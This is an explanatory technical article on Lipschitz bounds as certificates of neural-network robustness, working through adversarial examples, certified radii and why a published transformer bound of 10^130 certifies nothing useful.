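# Lipschitz bounds as certificates of neural network robustness, and why a bound of 10^130 is vacuous

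## What a Lipschitz bound is and how it certifies a prediction

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A Lipschitz bound is a proven limit on how much those scores can change when the input changes by a given amount. If the bound is low enough, it guarantees that no small change to the input, accidental or malicious, can alter the prediction, but a very high bound guarantees almost nothing. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) reports a bound of 10^264 for a language model with 145 million parameters.

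### Adversarial examples

Interest in such guarantees grew out of a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest perturbation, or change to the input, that would make the network misclassify each one. They used an optimisation routine that adjusted the pixels and penalised large adjustments. The search succeeded for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and a person could hardly see the difference. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

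Random noise does far less damage than perturbations chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with perturbations that changed a typical pixel by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. A network can therefore pass many tests with noisy images and still misclassify images with much smaller, deliberately chosen perturbations.

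Testing a network against chosen perturbations helps, but only against the search methods the tester has. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that better attacks broke many defences accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018 soon after the acceptances came out. They wanted a guarantee that covers all perturbations up to some size, including those nobody has thought of, and a Lipschitz bound can provide one.

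### The Lipschitz condition

Write f for the function from inputs to scores. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the number L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. With L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.3, wherever the input starts and whichever way it goes. The condition has to apply to the scores, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another and no finite L can cover a jump.

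If some L satisfies the inequality, so does every larger number. Newhouse and colleagues therefore distinguish a Lipschitz bound, which is any valid L, from the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest valid L. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but 10^264 is also a valid Lipschitz bound for it.

The Lipschitz constant of a trained network is usually unknown because computing it exactly is NP-hard, and every known exact method becomes intractable as networks grow. Proofs can still give upper bounds on the constant, and sampling can give lower bounds. Sampling uses the Jacobian norm, which is the network's greatest rate of output change at a particular input, over all directions. The constant is the least upper bound of this norm over all inputs, so the largest value in a finite sample is a lower bound on the constant.

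In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a classifier on points in a two-dimensional square, a case small enough to estimate the true Lipschitz constant as well as bound it from below and above. The Jacobian norms at the training points gave a lower estimate of 135.8, and a simple proof gave an upper bound of 389.1. The maximum norm over a million points sampled across the whole square was 144.2, close to the lower estimate. The input space of photographs is too large to sample that densely. Even a close lower estimate cannot certify a prediction, because the network could be steeper between the samples.

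A Lipschitz bound can also apply only to inputs in a given region, such as a ball around one image. The smallest valid bound for that region is the local Lipschitz constant, which never exceeds the global one and can be much lower.

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) notes in a footnote that any network with finite weights and Lipschitz activation functions has a finite L, so having one does not distinguish a network from others. The important exception is the standard attention layer of language models, which has a finite constant only on a limited region of inputs.

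### Why the norm matters

Each pair of double bars denotes a norm, which is a way of measuring length, and there are several to choose from. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Suppose every value in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, changes by one step of the usual 256-level scale. This perturbation has size 0.004 in ℓ∞ and 0.22 in ℓ2, which is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

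Converting a Euclidean guarantee into an ℓ∞ one shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 for a specially trained network on digit images with 784 pixels, which converts to 0.036 in ℓ∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) cites a result that standard Lipschitz networks give only a vanishingly small certified radius in that norm.

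The norm on the output matters just as much. Newhouse and colleagues state their bounds in a root-mean-square norm, which divides Euclidean length by the square root of the number of entries. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, a bound of 15 in their norm is a bound of about 0.86 in Euclidean terms on the same network. Text needs another kind of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes certificates that count how many characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. A value of L therefore has no definite meaning unless both norms are given. From here on, both norms are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

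### From single layers to a whole network

The easiest way to prove a bound for a network is to bound its parts and combine the results. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the same vector to two points doesn't change the distance between them, and ReLU never increases it, so a Lipschitz bound for multiplication by W is also a bound for the whole layer.

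The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. A matrix that stretches one direction threefold and halves the perpendicular direction has a spectral norm of 3. Most vectors grow by less, but a Lipschitz bound must cover the largest stretch. The spectral norm of W is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole layer.

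Two rules are enough to combine the parts of most networks:

- **Layers in sequence multiply.** If the first layer stretches a difference by at most L₁ and the next stretches whatever it receives by at most L₂, the pair stretches it by at most L₁ · L₂.
- **Branches that a network sums add.** If two branches receive the same input and the network adds their outputs, the bound is L₁ + L₂, because the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths.

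Most modern networks contain residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. By the rule for sums, a block whose layer has bound L has bound 1 + L, because passing the input through unchanged has bound 1.

Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives the product bound. Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the year before. Its eight layers with weights had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. None of these exceeds 11, but their product is about 790,000, not counting the normalisation steps between some layers. A network can reach its product bound only if every layer amplifies the same perturbation as much as it can, which may be impossible.

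### The certified radius

To get from L to a guarantee about a prediction, one more quantity is necessary. The margin M is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the prediction cannot change under any perturbation of Euclidean length less than

M / (√2 · L)

The argument takes four steps.

1. Let δ be the perturbation and v the resulting change in the list of scores. By the Lipschitz condition, the length of v is at most L · ‖δ‖.
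2. Pick any rival class. Before the perturbation it trailed the predicted class by at least M. It can catch up only if the predicted class loses points, the rival gains points, or both.
3. For a given length of v, the most damaging change takes an amount a from the predicted class, gives the same amount to the rival and leaves all other scores alone. The length of v is then √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, while the gap closes by 2a, which is √2 times that length. No other split closes the gap further.
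4. The gap after the perturbation is therefore at least M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖. It stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is less than M / (√2 · L).

This distance is a certified radius, meaning that the prediction provably stays the same within it. The factor of √2 applies to the Euclidean norm. Luo and colleagues prove a version for every ℓp norm, where the factor is 2^(1 − 1/p), or 2 for ℓ∞. The formula also holds with a local Lipschitz constant, as *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) sets out, provided the perturbed input stays inside the region where that constant is valid. Once L is available, certifying an image requires only one run of the network.

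Suppose a network gives a small colour image the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, so the margin is 2. The certified radius depends on L as follows, where a step is again one level of the 256-level pixel scale.

| Lipschitz bound L | Certified radius | Changes to a 32 × 32 colour image that provably leave "cat" in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | all 3,072 values by six steps each |
| 100 | 0.0141 | any thirteen values by one step each |
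| 1,000,000 | 0.00000141 | none, since one step in one value is already too much |

With L = 1, a perturbation of length 1 can narrow the gap between cat and dog by at most 1.41, leaving 0.59. Horse starts four points behind, so the prediction is safe from it out to twice the distance. With L = 1,000,000, the certificate is still correct, but it covers no image in the standard format except the original. AlexNet's product bound is close to the bound in that row.

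### Margin relative to L

A classifier's Lipschitz bound L can change without any change in its robustness, so the table does not rank networks from robust to fragile. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Dividing all the scores of a classifier with Lipschitz bound L by L gives a new classifier that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. The order of the scores stays the same, so the new classifier makes the same prediction on every input, and exactly the same perturbations fool it.

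The certified radius does not change either. In the bottom row of the table, dividing by a million turns the scores into 0.000005, 0.000003 and 0.000001. L falls to 1, the margin falls to 0.000002, and the radius is still 0.00000141 because it depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. If one network has a bound of 50 and another has a bound of 5,000, we cannot tell which is harder to fool, or even which has the larger certificates, without also knowing their margins.

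Béthune and colleagues prove that as training drives an unconstrained network's cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) towards zero, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. The loss keeps falling as the score for the right class rises, so some of that growth may come simply from the network scaling up its scores.

A large margin alone does not certify a prediction either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network was designed to be 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius was about 0.24. By the formula above, its margin must have been around 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's. The formula also implies that ResNet-56's Lipschitz constant is at least about 100, because the network lost 10.2 points of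 margin within 0.07.

### Certified accuracy and vacuous bounds

A certified radius applies to one input. To describe a whole network, researchers fix a radius and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions provably stay the same within that radius. Correctness is a separate condition because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the network classifies a cat as a truck with a large margin, the certificate guarantees the same error for every image within the certified radius.

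Certified accuracy can only understate the share of inputs that are safe. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated search for harmful perturbations. It can only overstate the share that are safe, because a better search might have broken more of them. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. At some radius, the certificate covers 40 of those 90, and an attack flips 25, leaving 65. The true share of safe images is then between 40% and 65%.

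If the bound is loose enough, the lower end of that range drops to zero. Such a bound is called vacuous, a term with two senses in this field. In the practical sense, a bound is vacuous if it certifies no input at any useful radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues remark that the radii certified by earlier methods based on global Lipschitz bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than the step between neighbouring pixel values, even for small networks. Whether a bound is vacuous in this sense depends on the margins and the perturbations of interest, so L = 100 could be vacuous in one case and useful in another.

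In the stricter sense, a bound is vacuous if it is looser than a limit we already knew. For example, if a network outputs probabilities, two of its outputs can never differ by more than √2 in Euclidean distance. A Lipschitz bound of a million improves on that limit only for perturbations smaller than 0.0000014. A bound of 10^264 is vacuous even for raw scores. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10^38, so for any perturbation that an image file can record, the number format limits the scores far more tightly than the Lipschitz bound does.

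A network with a vacuous bound is not necessarily fragile. Szegedy and colleagues stressed in 2013 that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist. A large bound means that an attempt to prove robustness failed. The fault may lie with the network or with the proof, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. Brau and colleagues likewise note that a model may be hard to deceive even if we have no way to prove it.

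Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to find out why certificates were so small for an ordinary network trained on digits. A certificate can fall short of the smallest harmful perturbation for three reasons. The bound may exceed the Lipschitz constant, the global constant may exceed the local one around the image, and the steepest change, which the local constant measures, may not run straight towards a wrong class. They estimated that these gaps shrank the certificate by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, respectively. The split is approximate because they had to use sampled lower estimates for both constants, but it suggests that most of the loss came from the bound. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. For a typical image, the true distance to the nearest error lay between these two values.

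## How a transformer came to have a bound of 10^130

Tsuzuku and colleagues' digit classifier had a bound about forty times its estimated Lipschitz constant. In July 2025, Newhouse and colleagues published finite bounds for six 145-million-parameter language models. One bound is 10, and the other five range from 10^105 to 10^264. The bound of 10^130 is for their version of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer design. They calculated it by compounding a formula for a single layer over the whole network, and the paper gives enough of the inputs to redo most of the calculation by hand.

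### Why standard attention has no finite bound

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through alternating MLP and attention blocks. An MLP block processes each vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a simple function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. An attention block mixes information between tokens.

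For each token, the attention block multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices to get three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then takes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant L in any ℓp norm. This is because the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, s and −s, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so its weights are equal and its output is 0. Increasing that token slightly raises the weight on s and lowers the weight on −s, which changes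 the output. The output's rate of change with respect to the token is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite L bounds this rate for all inputs.

There are two ways to get a finite Lipschitz constant despite this proof. One is to keep the inputs within a fixed range, though the constant then depends on the range. The other is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance and used the same matrix for queries and keys, which gave a Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm that grows a little faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

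Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, changed the formula differently, by rescaling every query, key and value to a length of about 1 so that the spread that caused the trouble could not grow. They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step that divides a token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, because its rate of change grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. They aimed to train image classifiers stably and proposed no robustness certificates.

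### The networks and their bounds

Newhouse and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer could keep a small bound throughout training and still perform well. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest hosted by *Modded-NanoGPT* to train a language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. They removed layer normalisation and the other stabilising devices, and swapped in components with finite bounds. After every training step, they also brought the norm of each weight matrix back under a chosen limit. They used three methods for this: spectral normalisation, which shrinks the whole matrix, and soft and hard caps, which mainly reduce the singular values that are too large.

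Accuracy in the table below is the share of tokens the network predicts correctly from the preceding text, measured on text held back from training. The largest activation is the largest number that appeared inside the network while it processed a batch of about 393,000 tokens.

| Network | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
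| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10^105 | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| Original speedrun network | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The modified network needed a cap of 16 and four times as much training text to match the original network's accuracy. With no cap, it failed to train. But the bound predicts accuracy poorly. The three networks with a cap of 8 differ in their bounds by a factor of 10^29 and in accuracy by less than two percentage points, and LipsFormer is less accurate than all three.

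The exponents are not very stable either. The paper gives bounds of 10 and 10^264 for two networks, and Newhouse's master's thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, gives 600 and 10^274 for networks with the same accuracies.

A much smaller transformer, with two million parameters, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2 when trained to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. Its loss was lower than a public baseline's (1.29 against 1.47), although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The network has only three attention blocks and three MLP blocks, so its bound compounds fewer times.

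### Rebuilding the LipsFormer figure

The LipsFormer row describes a reimplementation for text, which Newhouse and colleagues trained without any cap on the weights. They used their own optimiser, Muon, because the original one gave much worse results. To bound each attention layer they took a theorem from Qi and colleagues, by which the layer's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most

2N(N − 1) · ντ/√ε · ‖W_K‖ + 2(N − 1) · ντ/√ε · ‖W_Q‖ + 2N · ν/√ε · ‖W_V‖

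W_K, W_Q and W_V are the matrices that produce keys, queries and values, and the double bars stand for their spectral norms. The scale factors τ and ν multiply the attention scores and the output. The small number ε prevents division by zero when the layer rescales a vector to length 1. Newhouse and colleagues set N = 128, τ = 12, ν = 1 and ε = 10^-6, so 1/√ε is 1,000. The calculation is as follows.

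1. The coefficient of ‖W_K‖ is 2 × 128 × 127 × 12 × 1,000, or about 3.9 × 10^8. The other two coefficients are about 3.0 × 10^6 and 2.6 × 10^5, so the first term dominates unless the key matrix is unusually small.
2. The layer sits in a residual block that multiplies its output by a learned strength α before adding it to the input. The block's bound is therefore 1 + α times the layer's bound. The largest entries of α were typically around 0.5 for attention, which gives about 1.95 × 10^8 if ‖W_K‖ is 1.
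3. The network has 24 residual connections, half of them around attention layers. (The speedrun had dropped one attention layer, and Newhouse and colleagues restored it.) Raising 1.95 × 10^8 to the twelfth power gives about 3 × 10^99.
4. The published value is 1.97 × 10^129, which the paper's main table rounds up to 10^130. The remaining factor of about 6.5 × 10^29 has to come from the actual weight norms and the twelve MLP blocks.

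That remainder amounts to a factor of about 300 for each pair of attention and MLP blocks. For example, a hypothetical key matrix with norm 10 and an MLP block with bound 30 would together produce this factor. The accompanying data release, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, includes trained weights for the image classifiers and the Shakespeare model but not for this network, so outsiders cannot use it to find how the factor actually splits between attention and MLP blocks.

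| Source of the factor | Per attention layer | Over twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2N(N − 1), with N = 128 | 32,512 | 10^54 |
| 1/√ε, with ε = 10^-6 | 1,000 | 10^36 |
| Attention scale τ | 12 | 10^13 |
| Residual strength α | 0.5 | 10^-3.6 |
| Weight norms and MLP blocks | about 300 | 10^30 |

The constant ε accounts for 36 of the 129 orders of magnitude. It enters the bound because rescaling a very short vector to length 1 magnifies any change in it by up to 1/√ε. For a vector whose length is already near 1, the magnification is about 1, but the bound must cover very short vectors even if the network never produces one. Raising ε to 10^-4 would cut the bound by a factor of 10^12 while hardly affecting vectors of ordinary length. The official LipsFormer code sets ε to zero, for which the theorem gives no finite bound. Newhouse and colleagues chose 10^-6 to make the bound finite, so the exponent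 in 10^130 depends partly on their choice.

Small inefficiencies in the proof also compound across layers. All three terms of the theorem contain a factor of 2 as an upper bound on the norm of a particular matrix. In the Euclidean norm, that matrix never increases a vector's length, so a factor of 1 would suffice. Halving each layer's bound in this way would reduce the final bound by a factor of 2^12, or about 4,000.

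Most of the exponent was present before training. At the start, every weight matrix has norm 1 and every residual strength is 1/24, and the same formulas already give a bound of about 10^87. Qi and colleagues prove that with strengths set this way, the whole network's bound is at most e^κ at any depth, where κ is the largest bound of any block. This limit is small if κ is near 1, but if κ is 3.9 × 10^8, e^κ has about 170 million digits. Newhouse and colleagues avoided such a large limit by multiplying the separate factors for each block.

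### A discrepancy over N

Newhouse and colleagues describe N = 128 as the "head dimension", the length of the query and key vectors inside the attention layer. But in the theorem, N is the number of tokens. Qi and colleagues define their input as a sequence of N elements, each a vector of dimension D, and their proof sums over the N elements. The dimension of the vectors does not appear in the Euclidean bound.

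The two readings agree for a text of 128 tokens, but for anything longer, the theorem gives a larger bound than the published one. With 1,024 tokens, the factor 2N(N − 1) rises from 32,512 to about 2.1 million, and the final bound rises from 10^129 to about 10^151. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the speedrun moved to sequences of about 64,000 tokens in November 2024. With 65,536 tokens, the bound is roughly 10^194.

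The cited theorem therefore does not prove the bound of 1.97 × 10^129 for long texts. A more careful proof might still justify a number of that size, or a much smaller one, because the theorem is loose in its dependence on N. The error makes no practical difference to certification, since bounds of 10^129 and 10^194 are both too large to certify any useful robustness. However, the exponent is not reliable enough for fine comparisons with other rows of the table.

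### How the other bounds grow

The other five networks use dot-product attention, with the scores divided by the dimension d of the queries and keys instead of the usual √d. Kim and colleagues' result still applies, so the Lipschitz bound requires a limit on the size of the inputs. Newhouse and colleagues' algorithm first establishes such a limit, then uses it to bound the Lipschitz constant of each attention layer. It measures the size of a token's vector by its root mean square, and the size of a sequence by that of its largest token.

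1. **Bound the activations.** Each token starts with size at most 1. An attention block can enlarge it by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices, and an MLP block by the product of its two weight norms, divided by 1.1289. (That number comes from the MLP's activation function, a version of the common GELU function scaled down so that its slope never exceeds 1.) The residual connection then keeps 23/24 of the block's input and adds 1/24 of its output.
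2. **Bound each block.** For an MLP block, multiply its weight norms again. For attention, the central operation has the bound max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest possible sizes of the queries, keys and values. Step 1 supplies these sizes. The norms of the surrounding weight matrices multiply the result, and a fixed factor of 1/3 compensates for the input entering three times.
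3. **Compound.** If the network up to some point has bound L and the next block has bound B, the bound after the residual connection is L · (23/24 + B/24).

If every weight norm is exactly 1, no activation can exceed 1, so the attention operation and the block around it both have a bound of 1. With the residual connection, the bound is 23/24 + 1/24 = 1, and it stays at 1 however many layers the network has. The network's reported bound of 10 comes mostly from the last step, which multiplies the scores by 8. The rest probably arises because the approximate version of spectral normalisation lets weight norms exceed their cap by around 10%.

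With weight norms of 8, an attention block multiplies the bound by far more than the residual connection's factor of 1/24 can offset. In the first layer, the queries, keys and values can each have size 8, so the attention operation has a bound of 64. The surrounding matrices multiply this by another 64, giving the block a bound of 4,096. The residual connection reduces this to about 172. By the second layer, the activations may be six times larger, and the attention bound grows with the square of their size.

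| Attention layer | Ceiling on the size of its input | Bound for the block | Factor after the residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,096 | 172 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 1.5 × 10^5 | 6,400 |
| 6 | 8,700 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10^8 | 8.8 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^19 |

Multiplying the factors for all twelve attention layers and the MLP blocks between them gives about 10^137, close to the published 10^134 for spectral normalisation with a cap of 8. With norms of 16, the same calculation gives about 10^274, compared with 10^264 in the paper. The calculation should not match the published bounds exactly, because some of the trained matrices have norms below the cap.

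The calculation above also applies the factor of 1/3 when bounding the activations, as the definition of the attention block implies. The appendix omits the factor there, which would give a bound of about 10^176 for norms of 8. The appendix also divides the MLP block's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289, although the scaled activation function already has a maximum slope of 1. Correcting this would raise the final bound by a factor of at most 4.3.

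About 104 of the 137 orders of magnitude come from the increasing upper limit on the activations. The limit grows by a constant factor per layer, and each attention layer's bound contains the square of that limit, so the exponent of the final bound grows roughly with the square of the depth. LipsFormer avoids this mechanism by rescaling queries, keys and values in every layer, but the rescaling adds the same factor of hundreds of millions to the bound each time.

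The LipsFormer row also uses a different norm, the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence, while the others use the largest root-mean-square size of any token. If the input and output vectors have the same dimension, converting a bound from one norm to the other changes it by a factor of at most √N, which is 256 for a sequence of 65,536 tokens. A difference in dimension adds another modest factor. The conversion therefore matters little for a bound of 10^130, but it would matter a good deal for a bound of 10.

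### What a bound of 10^130 certifies

A language model chooses among tokens much as an image classifier chooses among classes, so the certified radius is again M / (√2 · L). For a generous margin of 10 and a bound of 10^130, the radius is about 7 × 10^-130. The unrounded bound of 1.97 × 10^129 gives a radius of 3.6 × 10^-129.

A perturbation here is a change to the vectors that represent the tokens. Computers usually store the entries of these vectors in a 32-bit format, where the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 1.2 × 10^-7. The certified radius is smaller than that gap by a factor of more than 10^121. Gaps are smaller near zero, but even the smallest, about 1.4 × 10^-45, is far larger than the radius. No two different inputs in this format are close enough for the certificate to cover both, so it guarantees only that the same input gives the same prediction.

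The bound is also vacuous in the stricter sense. Softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, never increases Euclidean distances, so 10^130 is also a bound for the probabilities. For a perturbation of 0.001, it limits the change in a probability to 10^127. A probability can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the bound adds information only for perturbations smaller than 10^-130.

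The network with a bound of 10 fares better, but its certificate still covers only slight numerical disturbances to the token vectors, not ordinary edits to the text. Suppose we measure its output scores in the same root-mean-square norm and it chooses among about 50,000 tokens, as GPT-2 does. Changing two scores by 5 each can overturn a margin of 10. Averaged over 50,000 scores, that is a root-mean-square change of only 0.032. Dividing by the bound of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.003, while the token vectors have size 1. Replacing a token with an unrelated one would typically move its vector by more than 1. The network also predicts only about half as many tokens correctly as the original.

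Brau and colleagues reviewed ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks in 2026 and knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design common in image recognition. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Small activations as evidence

Newhouse and colleagues suspected that their bounds were loose. Their evidence was that the largest activation was 160 in the network with a bound of 10^264, compared with 148,480 in the original speedrun network. They concluded that the first network operates far from the worst case.

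This does show that the first step of their algorithm is loose, at least on the text they tried. For norms of 8, the reconstruction above allows activations as large as 2.8 × 10^9 by the end of the network, but the largest they observed with spectral normalisation was 103. If someone could prove that no activation in that network ever exceeds 103, using this limit in the remaining steps would reduce the bound from about 10^137 to about 10^74, which is still vacuous.

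The size of the activations does not measure sensitivity, however. The function sin(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, yet its slope reaches a million. Adding 148,480 to a function's output makes the output large without changing how it responds to its input. To learn about sensitivity from activations, we would have to compare them before and after a small change to the input, and the paper reports only their size.

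The figures in the table support this. The largest activation is 292 in the network with a bound of 10^110 and 160 in the one with a bound of 10^264. LipsFormer's is 61, lower than in any of the networks with a cap of 8. Another baseline in the paper has no finite bound, and its largest activation is 1,464, about a hundredth of the speedrun network's.

A difference in activation functions also weakens the comparison with 148,480. The MLP blocks of the speedrun network use a function that squares positive numbers, so an input of 385 becomes about 148,000. Newhouse and colleagues replaced it with their scaled GELU function, which never increases a number's magnitude. Some of the thousandfold contrast may therefore come from that replacement rather than from the caps on the weights.

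It is still very plausible that the bounds are loose, because the calculation assumes so many worst cases at once. Testing this would require measuring how much these language models' outputs change under small perturbations. The paper reports such an experiment only for a small image classifier.

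## Why multiplying layer bounds overstates sensitivity

Newhouse and colleagues suspected that the bounds for their language models were loose. We can show mathematically why a product bound can exceed the Lipschitz constant, and by how much.

The excess comes from multiplying the Lipschitz constants of several layers, rather than from any single layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) proves that for a typical layer with a square weight matrix, the spectral norm is the exact Lipschitz constant, because some input puts every neuron at its steepest slope at once.

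### Directions that do not line up

A product bound allows for every layer stretching the same perturbation as much as it can. Take two matrices that each have a spectral norm of 3, with a semicolon between the rows:

A = [3, 0; 0, ½] and B = [½, 0; 0, 3]

Suppose a linear map A triples a vector's first coordinate and halves its second, while B does the reverse. Applying A and then B multiplies both coordinates by 1.5, so the combined map has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, but the product bound is 3 × 3 = 9. Applying A twice does reach 9, because A leaves the direction it stretches most unchanged, so the second application triples the vector's length in that direction again.

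Partial alignment preserves much of the product. If we apply A, rotate the result by 45 degrees and apply A again, the largest stretch is still 6.5, but it falls to 2.4 if we rotate by 80 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

An activation function sits between each pair of consecutive weight matrices. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) calculated how much stretch can pass through it when the layers' most-stretched directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the rest. The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their entries, and for random directions the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. ReLU can increase the overlap by zeroing the entries that give negative terms, leaving positive terms that add up to 1/π, or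 about 0.32. Each activation layer therefore reduces the stretch by a factor of at least about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its product bound would be too high by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

However, *MSign* (2026), a paper on unstable training of language models, reports that neighbouring layers tend to become more aligned during training. It also proves that the network's true sensitivity grows exponentially with depth if every layer stretches strongly enough and neighbouring layers are sufficiently aligned. Misalignment may therefore explain less of the bound's overestimate after training than before it.

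### Inactive neurons

Kuang and colleagues give an example with two neurons in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), then z = ReLU(−1000y)

Suppose a network computes y = max(0, 1000x) and then z = max(0, −1000y). The product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10^6. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive. This makes z equal to 0 for every x, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0.

Whether a neuron responds to a change in the input can depend on all the layers before it. Suppose the output is 1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(y)), where earlier layers compute y. The output changes at a rate of a million while y is between 0 and 1, and stays constant otherwise. If no input ever produces a y in that range, the steep part has no effect. Leaving it out of the bound would require proving which values y can take over all possible inputs, which is intractable in general for large networks. Removing LipsFormer's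 factor of 1/√ε would require a similar proof about the vectors inside that network.

### Biases

The fixed vector that a layer adds, called its bias, does not appear in the product bound at all. Yet biases determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same input. Consider a network that adds two neurons with the sine function as their activation:

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x + b)

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2 for every b. When b = 0, the two sines rise and fall together, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. When b = π, they cancel, and the output is always 0. In general the constant is 2|cos(b/2)|, which ranges from 0 to 2.

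The same happens with ReLU. In another example from Kuang and colleagues, 100 neurons receive the same input with a weight of 1, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1. The product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the neurons' outputs cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases also alternate between 1 and −1, the constant is 50.

More sophisticated calculations cannot avoid this problem if they use only the weight matrices, because the resulting bound must hold for the worst-case biases. The possible overstatement also grows with the number of neurons in a layer and can recur at each layer of a deep network.

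### One function, many product bounds

We can make a network's product bound as large as we like without changing what the network computes. Kuang and colleagues prove this for any ReLU network. They choose one neuron in a hidden layer and a positive number λ, then divide the neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiply its outgoing weights by λ.

1. The function stays the same, because λ · ReLU(z/λ) = ReLU(z) for every positive λ.
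2. The neuron's outgoing weights form a column of the next matrix, and that column is now λ times as long. A spectral norm is at least the length of any column, so the next matrix's norm grows at least in proportion to λ.
3. The incoming weights of the other neurons have not changed. They are rows of the earlier matrix, whose norm is at least the length of any row, so that norm cannot shrink to zero.
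4. The product of the two norms therefore grows without limit as λ increases.

For example, a network that only applies ReLU to each of its two inputs has two identity matrices as weights. Its product bound and its Lipschitz constant are both 1. Rescaling one neuron with λ = 1,000 changes the matrices to [0.001, 0; 0, 1] and [1000, 0; 0, 1]. Their norms are 1 and 1,000, so the bound rises to 1,000. With λ = 10^130, the bound is 10^130, although the network still gives the same output for every input.

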